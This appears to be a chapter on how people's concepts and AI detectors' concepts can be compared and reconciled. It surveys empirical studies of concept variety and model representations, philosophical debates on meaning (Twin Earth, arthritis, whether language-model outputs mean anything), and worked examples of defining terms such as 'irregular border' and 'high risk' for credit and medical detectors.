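Medical jargon might be a special case, since nobody expects the public to know it. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for variety in people's concepts for words that everybody knows. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about animals and the other half about US politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one target word, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and each time people also guessed how many out of 100 others would give the same answer.

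When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. Agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word. Marti and colleagues take this average to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The low end of the range is odd, because when a question has two possible answers, the share of matching pairs in a large group cannot fall noticeably below half. The agreement figure may therefore measure something stricter than matching answers, and the groups the study found are better evidence.

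The researchers found these groups with a statistical model that clusters people who gave similar answers. The model is biased toward few clusters and adds another only if this predicts people's answers sufficiently better. It also allows for the 12% of answers that people changed, so random slips should not produce extra clusters. With about 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

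A sample of 100 will miss some rare variants. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited catch, and Marti and colleagues borrowed their solution. In its simplest form the estimate is

S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of clusters found, n the number of people, f₁ the number of clusters with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 100 people fall into ten clusters, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. Many one-person clusters are a sign that more variants remain to be found. With a refined version of this formula, the researchers concluded that at least ten to thirty variants of a common noun's meaning exist in the population.

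Some of these variants are rare, so the chance that two people share one is more informative for a designer. That chance averaged 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the model found similar numbers of clusters. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed on whether they are graceful.

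Two people who would call exactly the same birds finches can still disagree on whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, so thirty variants of a concept need not produce thirty sets of labels. A concept detector only needs people to agree on which birds are finches. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement over seals could also be a disagreement about what "graceful" means. Counting clusters cannot settle whether such differences belong to the meaning of a word or only to people's beliefs.

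The guesses about other people are easier to interpret. For most questions, people estimated that about two thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Most people whose answer almost nobody else gave still believed they were in the majority. Estimates rose only for questions with very high agreement. So even if everyone on a design team is sure that "irregular employment" is clear, that is weak evidence that applicants will understand it as the team does.

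### Simulated respondents

Recruiting hundreds of patients or applicants is expensive, so a designer may consider having a language model answer for them. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether a model can reproduce the variety of human concepts. They gave the finch questions to ten open models. To simulate different people, they either told the models to answer as someone of a given race, gender, age, home town and occupation, or made the output more random.

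In the human data, the estimated probability that a population holds more than one concept per word was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Marti and colleagues had considered this nearly certain for every word, so the comparison with the models is more useful than the absolute values. Most simulated populations fell well short of the human figures, and only a few models reached them. Most models also showed no more variety for politicians than for animals. In a second task, which asked for the colour people associate with words such as "chalk", no model came close to human variety.

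Models trained further on human or AI preferences generally showed less variety than their counterparts without this training. Adding personas to the prompt did not solve the problem. Unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased variety more than a description of a person did, and the variety produced by such text is a poor model of how people differ.

All ten models were small (7 billion parameters) and are now several generations old. A current model may do better, but a designer would need real human answers to find out. Until then, simulated patients are best used only to try out the questions, because if they agree with each other too much, a disputed term would look settled.

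### Concepts that people choose and concepts that help the model

People and a model can agree on what every term means and still differ on which terms matter. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) measured this difference on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. They grouped the 112 attributes into 28 concepts, such as "wing colour" and "bill shape", and built a model that can identify a bird from any subset of these concepts without retraining. During training, they hid random subsets and marked which concepts were missing, so that the network could distinguish a hidden value from a real zero.

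The best subset of size k is defined as the concept set C that maximises I(Y;C), the mutual information between the species Y and the concepts. This equals H(Y) − H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the species before knowing the concept values minus the uncertainty that remains after.

For example, identifying one of four equally common species takes 2 bits of information. Wing colour separates two of the species from the other two, and belly colour separates the same two pairs. Bill shape distinguishes the two species within each pair. Each concept provides 1 bit on its own. Wing colour and belly colour together still provide only 1 bit, because they make the same distinction, but wing colour and bill shape together provide 2. A method that ranked the concepts one at a time would miss this difference.

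There are 376,740 ways to pick six concepts out of 28, too many to try for every photograph. Barker and colleagues tested two shortcuts. The more successful one starts with all 28 concepts and repeatedly drops the one whose removal leaves the model least uncertain. With six concepts chosen this way for each photograph, the model named 76.1% of the birds correctly, its best result, compared with 75.3% when it used all 28.

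A short list also makes each correction more effective. In one case, the model misidentified a red-winged blackbird, and changing "solid wings" to "multi-coloured wings" fixed the answer. In simulations with correct values, the models with few concepts gained more accuracy from the same number of corrections than the models with many.

The researchers then asked 30 people in the United States to look at 30 bird photographs each and tick the concepts relevant to predicting the species. The resulting 900 selections form a public dataset, CUB-Sel. When several people saw the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average. Participants often ticked "shape" and "bill length", which the algorithm rarely chose, and rarely ticked "nape colour" or "under-tail colour". Some said they had trouble understanding such terms.

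When Barker and colleagues gave the model only the concepts that people had ticked, it did worse than with random sets of the same size, whatever the size. But the study measured how useful the concepts were to the model, and the participants never had to identify a bird themselves, so the result doesn't show that people are bad at knowing how to recognise one. Shape, for example, may be very useful to someone watching a gull from a cliff but nearly useless to a network that already has the colour of every part of the bird. A less important limitation is that the participants were not necessarily bird experts, who might choose differently.

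The finding creates a trade-off for a review vocabulary. The six concepts that best support the model's answer may include one the reviewer cannot check, while a list the reviewer finds natural may make the predictions less accurate. Barker and colleagues let users adjust the selection, but expect that doing so will usually make the predictions worse. They also warn that removing a sensitive concept from the list does not remove its influence, because other concepts may be correlated with it.

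### Comparing how concepts are organised

People organise concepts into hierarchies. An oak is a tree, and a tree is a plant. Someone who can't tell an oak from a maple still knows that neither is a motorcycle. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) tests whether a model's mistakes fit such a hierarchy. The method assumes that a model confuses things it represents as similar.

The method starts from a hierarchy of classes that people have already written down. For each image, it takes the model's probabilities for the specific classes and adds them up at each higher level, so the probability of "flower" is the sum for poppies, roses, tulips, orchids and sunflowers. The "abstraction match" is how much the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, falls from one level to the next one up.

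Boggust and colleagues show three images for which the model's probabilities split roughly 60/20/20. The table gives the match for three such splits, assuming the shark has the 60% in the second split.

| Classes among which the model is undecided | Entropy over classes | Entropy over broader categories | Abstraction match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three species of tree | 1.37 bits | 0 bits | 1.37 bits |
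| Shark (60%), whale and dolphin (20% each) | 1.37 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Three classes from unrelated categories | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits | 0 bits |

In the first row, the model's uncertainty is only about the species of tree. In the third, its uncertainty does not fit the human categories at all. A plain accuracy score would treat mistakes in the two cases as equally bad.

The researchers applied this to a network that sorts tiny photographs into 100 classes and gets 67.7% right. In nearly half of its decisions, the network was confident of one class or at least of one broader category, and these decisions contained only 18% of its mistakes. About half of the mistakes came from images for which its confidence was split among four or more unrelated concepts. The network had learned some human categories well. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping these classes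 as "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty.

Some of the mismatches suggest flaws in the human categories. Sharks are classed as fish and whales as mammals, but they look alike in a picture 32 pixels wide, and the picture is the network's only input. The dataset also splits vehicles into two categories only because its makers wanted exactly five classes in each. A designer who finds a mismatch can retrain the model, collect better data or change the hierarchy, but the score doesn't show which is right.

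The method also works from the model's uncertainty, so it misses cases where a model is confident and correct for a bad reason, such as relying on the ruler next to a melanoma. In those cases there is no spread of probabilities to examine. It also needs an existing hierarchy of concepts, which favours fields with formal, written knowledge over groups such as credit applicants, few of whom have published a hierarchy of their own.

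### An audit of hospital codes

Boggust and colleagues also used the method to compare an expert standard with the way people apply it. Hospitals record patients' illnesses and procedures with codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Organization maintains. The researchers audited MIMIC-III, a collection of real hospital records that many developers use to train coding systems. Without using a trained model, they placed the codes that staff had assigned to 3,372 patient notes on the official hierarchy of the classification's ninth revision, which has 21,116 entries on seven levels.

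Four experts examined the result, two of them medical coders and two who oversee the use of the codes at national health organisations. Much of it matched their experience. For example, codes for diabetes and high blood pressure often appeared together, as the conditions do in patients. But the records came from a large hospital and contained few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so a system trained on them might do badly in a maternity clinic.

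The experts worried more about the number of "other" and "unspecified" codes. These codes are for cases where the hospital cannot find out more, and the coders said that good practice often means going back to the doctor for details. One called this many unspecified codes "a no, no". A model trained on the records would learn to overuse the codes too, and would still show high agreement with the labels.

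The audit was exploratory, involved only four people, and did not compare the method with an ordinary review of the records. Even so, it shows that "expert category" can mean either the definition in the standard or the pattern in the labels. A detector learns the pattern, but the people who rely on it will probably assume it uses the definition. The gap between the two can also be a reason to revise the standard. The classification's next revision made many codes more specific, which partly addressed the problem the experts noticed.

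### Language models and vision models

Two studies from 2025 compare human and machine categories on a larger scale. *From Tokens to Thoughts*, by Shani and colleagues, uses human data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people sorted everyday items into categories and rated how typical each one was. The language models' internal representations grouped the items into broad categories much as people do, but they were considerably worse at reproducing typicality judgments, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

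The study also scored both sets of categories on a trade-off between compression and meaning. Good compression means few, tidy categories that can be described briefly, but it loses detail about individual members. The language models' categories were more efficient by this measure. Shani and colleagues interpret the apparent inefficiency of human categories as a result of people needing flexible concepts that work in many contexts. For oversight, this suggests that agreement on clear cases can be misleading. A detector may match people on which things are birds but differ on the marginal members, the cases people are most likely to contest.

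In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*), Muttenthaler and colleagues found a related weakness in vision models, which do not capture all the levels of human categories, from fine distinctions to coarse ones. They trained a teacher model to imitate people's judgements about which of three images is the odd one out, then used it to adjust the representations of existing vision models. The adjusted models matched human similarity judgements more closely, including on a new set of questions at several levels of abstraction. They also performed better on a range of other tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of images.

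Disagreement between people and a model therefore comes partly from training, and a developer can reduce it. Muttenthaler and colleagues used human judgement to reshape the model's representations, which also improved its performance. Barker and colleagues used it to decide what an already trained model could see, and the concepts that people picked for the birds made the model perform worse. Neither study involved the specialised terms of a clinic or a bank. For those, a developer would first have to decide whose judgements the teacher model should imitate.

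## Telling a difference in meaning from a difference in belief

A kappa of 0.39 shows that two dermatologists often disagree about whether a lesion has an "irregular border", but not why. If they mean different things by the phrase, both can be right about every lesion, but if they mean the same thing, one of them is wrong about each lesion they dispute.

When two people apply a label differently, the remedy depends on whether they mean different things by it. If they do, the designer should relabel, either by splitting the entry in two or by writing a definition and finding a phrase that fits it. If they mean the same thing, the designer should find out who is right and correct the other, perhaps with training or better photographs. "Correcting" a dermatologist who meant something else destroys labels that were accurate in her own sense. Relabelling a plain mistake gives it its own entry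 in the vocabulary, where nobody is likely to question it again.

The delivery driver who disputes "irregular employment" is in a similar position. She has had one employer for six years, but her hours change every week. If she takes the phrase to mean changing jobs and the lender takes it to mean changing income, both are right, and a label such as "income varies from month to month" would settle the dispute. If she accepts the lender's definition but says her income hardly varies, someone has to check her bank statements.

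In the 1970s, several philosophers argued that asking people to define a word can give the wrong answer about what they mean by it, because a word's meaning depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community. This view is called semantic externalism. Internalists hold that meaning depends only on what is in the speaker's mind.

### Twin Earth and the elm tree

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam (1975) attacked a pair of traditional assumptions, that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain state of mind and that the meaning determines the word's extension, the set of things it applies to. Together they imply that two people in exactly the same state of mind cannot use a word for different things.

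Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a distant planet like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is not H2O. The liquid has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, and at normal temperatures it looks and tastes like water. The people on Twin Earth speak English and call it "water".

1. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have exactly the same thoughts and feelings about what they call "water".
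2. Oscar's word applies to H2O, and his double's word applies to XYZ.
3. So two people can be in the same state of mind and use a word for different things.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which a critic could reject by saying that in 1750 the word covered both liquids and that chemists later narrowed it. Putnam replies that people teach the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water", meaning that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as this. Finding out whether some other liquid is the same may take centuries. An English speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake, and chemistry corrected the mistake without changing the meaning. Putnam says the same about Archimedes, who might have called a piece of metal gold when modern tests would show that it isn't. Putnam asks who is to say that Archimedes was wrong and answers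 "We are", on the basis of the best theory available today. He admits that this will not impress people who doubt that later theories are better descriptions of the same things.

Putnam also used himself as an example. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he had the same concept of both. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he relied on other people who could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, many people wear gold rings, but only a few need to know how to test whether the metal is gold. Putnam compared some words to a hammer, which one person can use alone, and others to a steamship, which needs a crew. His example of a word without this division of labour is "chair".

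Most of the melanoma patients Walter and colleagues interviewed had a wrong mental picture of a melanoma. On Putnam's account, they still meant melanoma when they used the word, so they needed a better leaflet rather than a different term.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Water and elms have a nature that scientists can discover, but most entries in a credit vocabulary do not. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) is therefore closer to the designer's problem, and its example also has three steps.

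1. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, for instance that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with the thigh.
2. Now imagine that the man's body, experiences and behaviour are exactly the same up to that conversation, but that doctors and dictionaries in his community use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
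3. In the imagined community, the word does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. So he has no beliefs about arthritis at all. He has beliefs about the wider group of ailments, and what he tells his doctor is correct.

The man is internally the same in both cases, so the difference in what he believes must come from the people around him. Burge extends the argument from words to thoughts, and from words whose meaning depends on a hidden nature to words with ordinary dictionary definitions.

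Internalists have two main replies. Some accept that the community settles what "arthritis" applies to, but say there is also a private kind of content that is the same in both cases and explains what the man does. Others say he had his own concept all along, one that covers thighs, and that what he said was true in his own sense. On that reading, the doctor taught him about a word, not about his leg. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks both internalists and externalists have greatly overestimated what the example shows.

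Suppose the man had ticked "arthritis" on a form because of his thigh. An externalist would call the entry false, while an internalist could call it a true report of something else. Both would have to agree that the entry could mislead the next doctor who read it. They would disagree about whether the man needs to learn a fact about arthritis or how the form uses the word.

Not all philosophers accept externalism, although Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now." Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that externalism is true of human languages only because of how people happen to behave. Speakers tend to give way when experts correct them, which is a sign of deference, meaning that they intend others to settle what the word applies to. If people refused to give way, an internalist account would fit their language better.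 A designer can therefore use the externalists' insight without settling the whole dispute, by asking whether particular users defer on a particular term.

### Testing the intuitions on ordinary speakers

Twin Earth rests on the intuition that XYZ is not water, and experimenters have tested whether the public shares it.

Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) tested essentialism, by which they mean the intuition that what a natural-kind word applies to depends on the kind's hidden nature. They argued in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts* that the critical test is a discovery about a whole category rather than a single member. Learning that one cat is a robot reveals little about what "cat" means. If every cat turned out to have always been a robot, an essentialist would expect people to say that these are still cats and we were wrong about them. Someone who takes "animal" to be part of the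 meaning of "cat" should say that there never were any cats. They concluded that people do not use words as essentialism requires, and that the results fit accounts in which people's concepts change with the discovery. Critics have since argued that the study does not undermine externalism, and two further experiments supported a strict version of externalism, in which people assume a hidden essence that determines what the word applies to.

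In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) found a pattern that may explain why the evidence conflicts. They described four ways people might decide whether something is water, and each predicts a different reaction to the liquid on Twin Earth.

| What people go by | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Surface properties only, such as being clear and drinkable | It is water |
| Deeper properties only, such as chemical composition | It is not water |
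| Both kinds, combined in a single judgment | Water, not water or "sort of water", depending on the weights |
| Both kinds, in two separate judgments | Water in one sense, not water in another |

In four experiments, people tended to agree both that there is a sense in which the liquid is water and that, if you think about what it really means to be water, there is a sense in which it is not truly water at all. A survey that allows only "yes" or "no" would force such people to choose, and small changes in wording could push them either way.

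The answer may also vary from word to word. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) compared several theories with people's use of words for biological kinds and concluded that no single theory fits all natural kind terms. In some cases a description determines what the word applies to, in others the word's causal history does, and in others the two work together or the word has two meanings.

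*Water is not H2O* complicates the role of experts in the Twin Earth story. It points out that externalists often assume that everyday kinds match scientific ones. If the kinds don't match, a person can be willing to defer to experts who have no single category for the everyday word. Dermatology may have this problem too, since it has two competing terminologies for the same structures.

These experiments are mainly about hidden natures and test deference to experts only indirectly. Someone could believe that water has a hidden nature but distrust chemists, and a borrower could accept the lender's definition of "irregular employment" without thinking that irregular employment has a hidden nature. Burge's patient needs only to accept correction. The experiments still give designers a reason to allow "in one sense yes, in another no" as an answer. A patient who answers this way about "irregular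 border" may be using two criteria, and the vocabulary might need an entry for each.

### What a credit score is about

We cannot ask a detector whether it would accept correction. To tell whether it is wrong or means something else, we first have to know what gives its output a meaning. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) raises this question with an invented mortgage applicant, Lucie. A network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, which is very poor, and the bank turns her down. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but these do not answer her question.

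Cappelen and Dever argue that an output's meaning comes from the system's history and surroundings, so they think the bank is looking for it in the wrong place. Similarly, a banknote's value comes from how people use it, so nobody could discover why it is valuable by examining its threads under a microscope. Cappelen and Dever model their view on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. Someone introduces a name for a person, and others pick it up intending to use it for the same person. Later speakers can then refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them.

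The account doesn't fit SmartCredit as it stands, because SmartCredit has no intentions and has never pointed at anything. Cappelen and Dever therefore remove the features specific to humans and look for something in the system's history that plays the same role. They find it in the training, where people labeled past cases "high risk" or "low risk" and the training procedure adjusted the network until its outputs matched these labels. This anchors the output to the property of being high risk.

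The proposal leaves several choices open, including which property a label anchors the network to. Suppose a programmer labels thousands of past borrowers and mistakenly marks three who repaid, A, B and C, as high risk. One version of the theory anchors the network to whatever property all the cases with that label share, which would be something like "high risk, or one of A, B and C". Another anchors it to the property the programmer intended to mark. The second version is more useful for a concept detector because it lets an auditor call those three labels errors. Under the first, mislabelled moles would change what the detector's "irregular border" means, and the detector could correctly identify a category that nobody wanted.

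How the developer scores the network during training may also matter. Suppose the network gives a high-risk borrower only a 1% probability of being high risk. The penalty is 1.960 under the Brier score and 2 under log-loss, two common measures. If the network instead gives a probability of 0.1%, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2%, to 1.996, while the log-loss penalty rises by 50%, to 3. Log-loss therefore pushes a network harder to avoid extreme errors. If bitcoin speculators are the hardest borrowers to assess, one version of the theory might anchor the output to "high risk", and another to "bitcoin speculator or high risk".

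Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing whichever of these versions gives people the most knowledge when they use the system. That choice depends on how many speculators apply and whether the bank lends to them. The same network could therefore, it seems, mean different things at two banks, which would be awkward for a regulator who wants to compare the banks' refusals.

Cappelen and Dever apply the account to final outputs and leave internal states for later work. The account extends easily to a concept bottleneck model, where people have labelled every concept. A sparse autoencoder's features have no such labels, and the anchoring story gives them no meaning, so the name a researcher later attaches to one is a hypothesis about what it responds to. Cappelen and Dever also admit that they have not given Lucie a justification for her score. They have tried to explain how the system's output can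 mean that she is high risk, which they see as a first step.

### Concepts that no human word matches

In their later paper on alien content, Cappelen and Dever consider systems whose outputs mean something that no human word expresses. They imagine a community in which people are dying younger. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather, crime reports and traffic data and identifies a crucial factor, pointing to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor may be a disease that doctors have not discovered, or something that does not fit "disease", "violence" or any other existing category.

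An AI system's output can contain a familiar word with an unfamiliar meaning. If a system prints "Lucie is high risk", "high risk" could refer to a category that matches no human concept. People could not then translate the output, but they could approximate it with a similar or partly overlapping concept of their own, or add the new concept to their language by deferring to the system.

Cappelen and Dever distinguish two forms of this deference. "Gloobish" could mean "has whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can introduce such a word, but doing so teaches them almost nothing. In the more valuable form, "gloobish" would mean the feature itself, as Putnam's "elm" meant elms. It is uncertain whether people can defer to a machine this way, since deferring to someone may involve respecting them and believing that they know more.

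This adds a third possibility to the designer's two. When a detector labelled "malignant" and a pathologist disagree, one of them may be wrong about malignancy, they may have different familiar concepts, or the detector may have a concept nobody has described. The third possibility should not be used to excuse every error. Cappelen and Dever mock that excuse with the example of a pet rock whose owner insists that it is saying "it is snowing" because of the position of its quartz crystals. Anyone who claims that a detector has its own concept has to explain why its output means anything at all, and an unusual pattern of errors is not enough.

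### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Mahant, in a review of Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible*, points out that the book builds on the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as human texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that the outputs seem meaningful but deny that they are. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the right kind of intentions.

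Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita says it because she believes an animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she meant. The intention does not have to be conscious or explicit, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she used the word. They argue that a language model has nothing comparable. It breaks text into tokens that often do not match words, and it learns only which tokens tend to follow others.

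An externalist might answer that the model defers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) the view that it is enough for the user of a word to have picked it up from a community that already used it with that meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this weak deference and consider it too weak. In Kripke's account, a person who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to Cappelen and Dever's view that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that the system associates with it. If most texts about a Muhammad are about a famous boxer, then on this view a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

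Two parts of the argument seem weaker than the rest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it means the animal or the equipment, but this is true only of the first step. The later layers of a transformer, the standard type of language model, adjust the encoding to the surrounding words. If the adjusted encoding explains which words come next, it begins to fit their own description of an implicit intention. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. They argue that a model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so its outputs cannot be sensitive to meaning. But Oscar and his double also have the same brain states, and externalists still conclude that their words differ in meaning.

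Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to externalism as internalists. They grant that it may work for names such as "Peano" and for some natural kinds, but they say that words such as "democracy" and "love" are linked only to concepts in people's minds, not to an object in the world. In their view, people understand each other because their individual languages overlap enough. They also see a problem with denying that a model's words refer to anything. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography refers to nobody, the public can no longer say that the biography itself is false, only that some reader's interpretation of it is. Yet their own position comes close to having the same problem, because they think that a model's output can be true or false only in relation to human judgments.

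Hattiangadi and Schoubye use what they call ersatz meaning to explain why the outputs are useful. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence, people would read it as if somebody had written it. People read a model's text the same way, and can learn a lot by doing so.

The argument has less force for an image classifier than for a chatbot, because a developer with intentions chose the word "malignant" and attached it to one of the outputs. The argument applies better to systems like that of Patrício and colleagues, in which a language model gives the diagnosis. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a clinic that passes on this text cannot treat it as the machine's testimony, and would itself have to vouch for a particular reading of it.

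### What makes "malignant" or "creditworthy" correct

Cappelen and Dever also discuss a more modest rival to their own position, which drops the question of meaning and treats an output only as evidence, much as a doctor might treat a raised temperature. They object that a detector trained on photographs of stop signs may really respond to some complicated pattern of pixels. A few pieces of tape can stop that pattern from coinciding with stop signs, so a good record on past photographs may not carry over to new ones. This objection is serious, but a developer can respond by testing the detector on new and altered photographs.

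Applied to a detector that labels a lesion "malignant", the four positions come out as follows.

| Position | What makes the label correct | Who could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism | The lesion belongs to the kind that the training anchored the output to | Whoever can best identify that kind, including future experts with better tests |
| Internalism | The lesion fits the concept of the person who uses the word | Someone who shares that concept and examines the lesion |
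| No meaning | Nothing in the output itself, though what people take it to say can be true | Whoever can check the reader's interpretation |
| Evidence only | The label is neither correct nor incorrect, only more or less reliable | Anyone with enough results from later cases |

The choice of position makes little practical difference for "malignant", because a pathologist can examine the tissue, and patients, dermatologists and developers will normally accept the result. If the detector relied on a ruler in the photograph, externalism gives the most natural description, which is that the detector was wrong about malignancy even though it was right about the ruler.

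The positions lead to different conclusions about a detector that changes after training. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories until it often contradicts its original labels. It may have become better than doctors at finding cancer. It may have found a sounder medical category, because "cancer" turned out to lump different conditions together. Or it may now track some random feature of blood chemistry. There may be no answer to whether its output is still about cancer until people decide how to treat such cases, but a clinic can act before then. If tissue tests support the detector over the old labels, the clinic should correct the labels. If the detector is sorting by a different condition, the clinic should relabel its output, even if the new category is useful.

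Nobody can check whether an applicant is creditworthy the way a pathologist can check a diagnosis. Cappelen and Dever describe SmartCredit's training in two ways without discussing the difference. In one place the labels are scores that human assessors gave to past applicants, and in another they record who defaulted. A network trained on the scores could reproduce the assessors' prejudices and have no errors when measured against its labels. Labels that record defaults are at least based on something that happened, but the lender still chose what counts as a default and over what period.

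Lucie also can't easily prove either network wrong. The bank refused her the mortgage, so nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it. Even repayment would not refute a high-risk score, because most people with a 30% chance of default repay. Testing the scores requires repayment records from groups of similar borrowers, which an auditor may have but Lucie does not. She can contest the facts that went into her score, or argue that a forecast of default is not what "creditworthy" means.

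The lender's skill at predicting defaults does not give it authority over what "creditworthy" means. Putnam's jeweller can settle what is gold because everyone who cares about gold is content to rely on such experts. The lender is a party to the dispute, and applicants have not agreed to rely on it. "Creditworthy" also suggests that a person deserves trust, which a default rate does not measure. The lender can still define "high risk" as "more than a 20% predicted chance of missing three payments within two years", but it should print that definition and not claim to have discovered what creditworthiness is.

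Many terms fall between these two. For "irregular border", there is a profession to defer to, but its members often disagree about such criteria. A patient who defers to dermatologists in general therefore inherits an unsettled meaning. For such terms the designer has to name the authority, for example a written standard or a specific panel, and check that the training labels follow it. (If experts and surroundings really fix meanings, a design team may also have less power to redefine a common word than it assumes.)

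### Questions to put to the parties

A designer can take a few disputed cases to the people who disagree and ask the following.

- Can you describe this case without using the word? If the driver and the loan officer agree on her employer, her hours and her monthly income, and still disagree about "irregular employment", the dispute is probably about the phrase. If they disagree about her income, it is about a fact.
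- If the written definition went against your answer, would you say that you had been wrong, or that the definition is about something else? Burge's patient would say that he had been wrong. The woman who called the edges of her mole sharp might answer that they are sharp, whatever dermatologists mean by "irregular". This calls for a different label on the form she fills in.
- Whose judgment would you accept, and is there anyone whose judgment you would not accept? An applicant may trust a court or a consumer group on "creditworthy" but not the lender. If two parties name different authorities, more evidence about the case will not settle the matter.
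- Suppose everything you can see stayed the same, but the laboratory result came back the other way. Would the word still apply? This is Twin Earth in a clinic. Someone who says that a mole with a clear biopsy is "still a bad one" is using the word for its appearance. Someone who says "in one way yes, in another no" may need two entries.

The setting can distort the answers. A patient may agree out of politeness, and an applicant who needs the money will probably accept any definition the loan officer proposes. It is better for someone with no say in the decision to ask the questions, and to do so before telling people what the expert thinks. It also helps to come back a week later with a new case and see whether the person applies the term as the expert does, because someone who was only being polite may go back to the old use.

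For a detector, the designer has to put the questions to its makers, who should be able to say what instructions the labellers had, who settled the doubtful cases, and which labels they would now withdraw. If the detector has copied labels they would withdraw, it has learned their mistakes and needs correcting. If they stand by the labels but the written definition differs from them, they should change the name or collect new labels. If the labels and the definition agree but the detector departs from both, the developer can test what it responds to, for instance by removing the ruler from the photograph. Leakage could also cause the mismatch.

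## Judging which concept ought to govern

A lender may know exactly what its detector's "high risk" applies to and what applicants take the phrase to mean, and still have to choose between the two concepts. Philosophers call this work conceptual engineering. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) collects much of the recent debate. In the introduction, Cappelen describes the work as assessing a concept, proposing an improvement and trying to get people to adopt it. Someone who finds a concept defective can live with it, abandon it, improve it or replace it for certain purposes.

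### Carnap's four criteria

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described an early version of the method, which he called explication: replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. One of his examples is "fish", which in everyday use could include whales and dolphins. Because these mammals differ from other aquatic animals in anatomy and evolution, Carnap proposed replacing the everyday notion with a scientific one, "piscis", that excludes them (Grote and Huang, 2026, *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*). The new concept was better for biology because a greater number of general statements are true of all its members, not because it corrected a factual mistake about whales.

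Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria.

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one for the purposes they have in mind.
- Exactness: it has clear rules of use.
- Fruitfulness: it supports many general statements, such as scientific laws.
- Simplicity: its definition and the laws that use it are simple.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity counts only once a concept has satisfied the other three criteria of similarity, exactness and fruitfulness. Isaac (2021) revises this scheme in *Which Concept of Concept for Conceptual Engineering?*. He treats similarity as a condition that every replacement must meet, and ranks fruitfulness first, exactness second and simplicity third. But he thinks simplicity can sometimes outrank exactness, because people won't adopt a concept they find too complicated.

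### Two definitions of "high risk"

Suppose a lender is considering two definitions of a high-risk borrower. Under the forecast definition, a borrower is high risk if the model predicts a more than 20% chance that she will miss three payments within two years. Under the affordability definition, she is high risk if, in at least three of the past twelve months, the repayment would have taken more than half of what she had left after rent, bills and existing debts.

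The delivery driver from the earlier examples earns between $2,400 and $3,600 a month, pays $2,000 in rent and bills, and wants a loan with monthly repayments of $250. In four lean months she had $400 left, and the repayment would have taken 62.5% of it, so she is high risk under the affordability definition. She has never missed a payment, and the model's forecast is a 12% chance that she will, so she is not high risk under the forecast definition. A salaried manager with $1,500 left every month and two old loans in arrears has a forecast of 31%, which makes him high risk under the forecast definition but not under the affordability definition.

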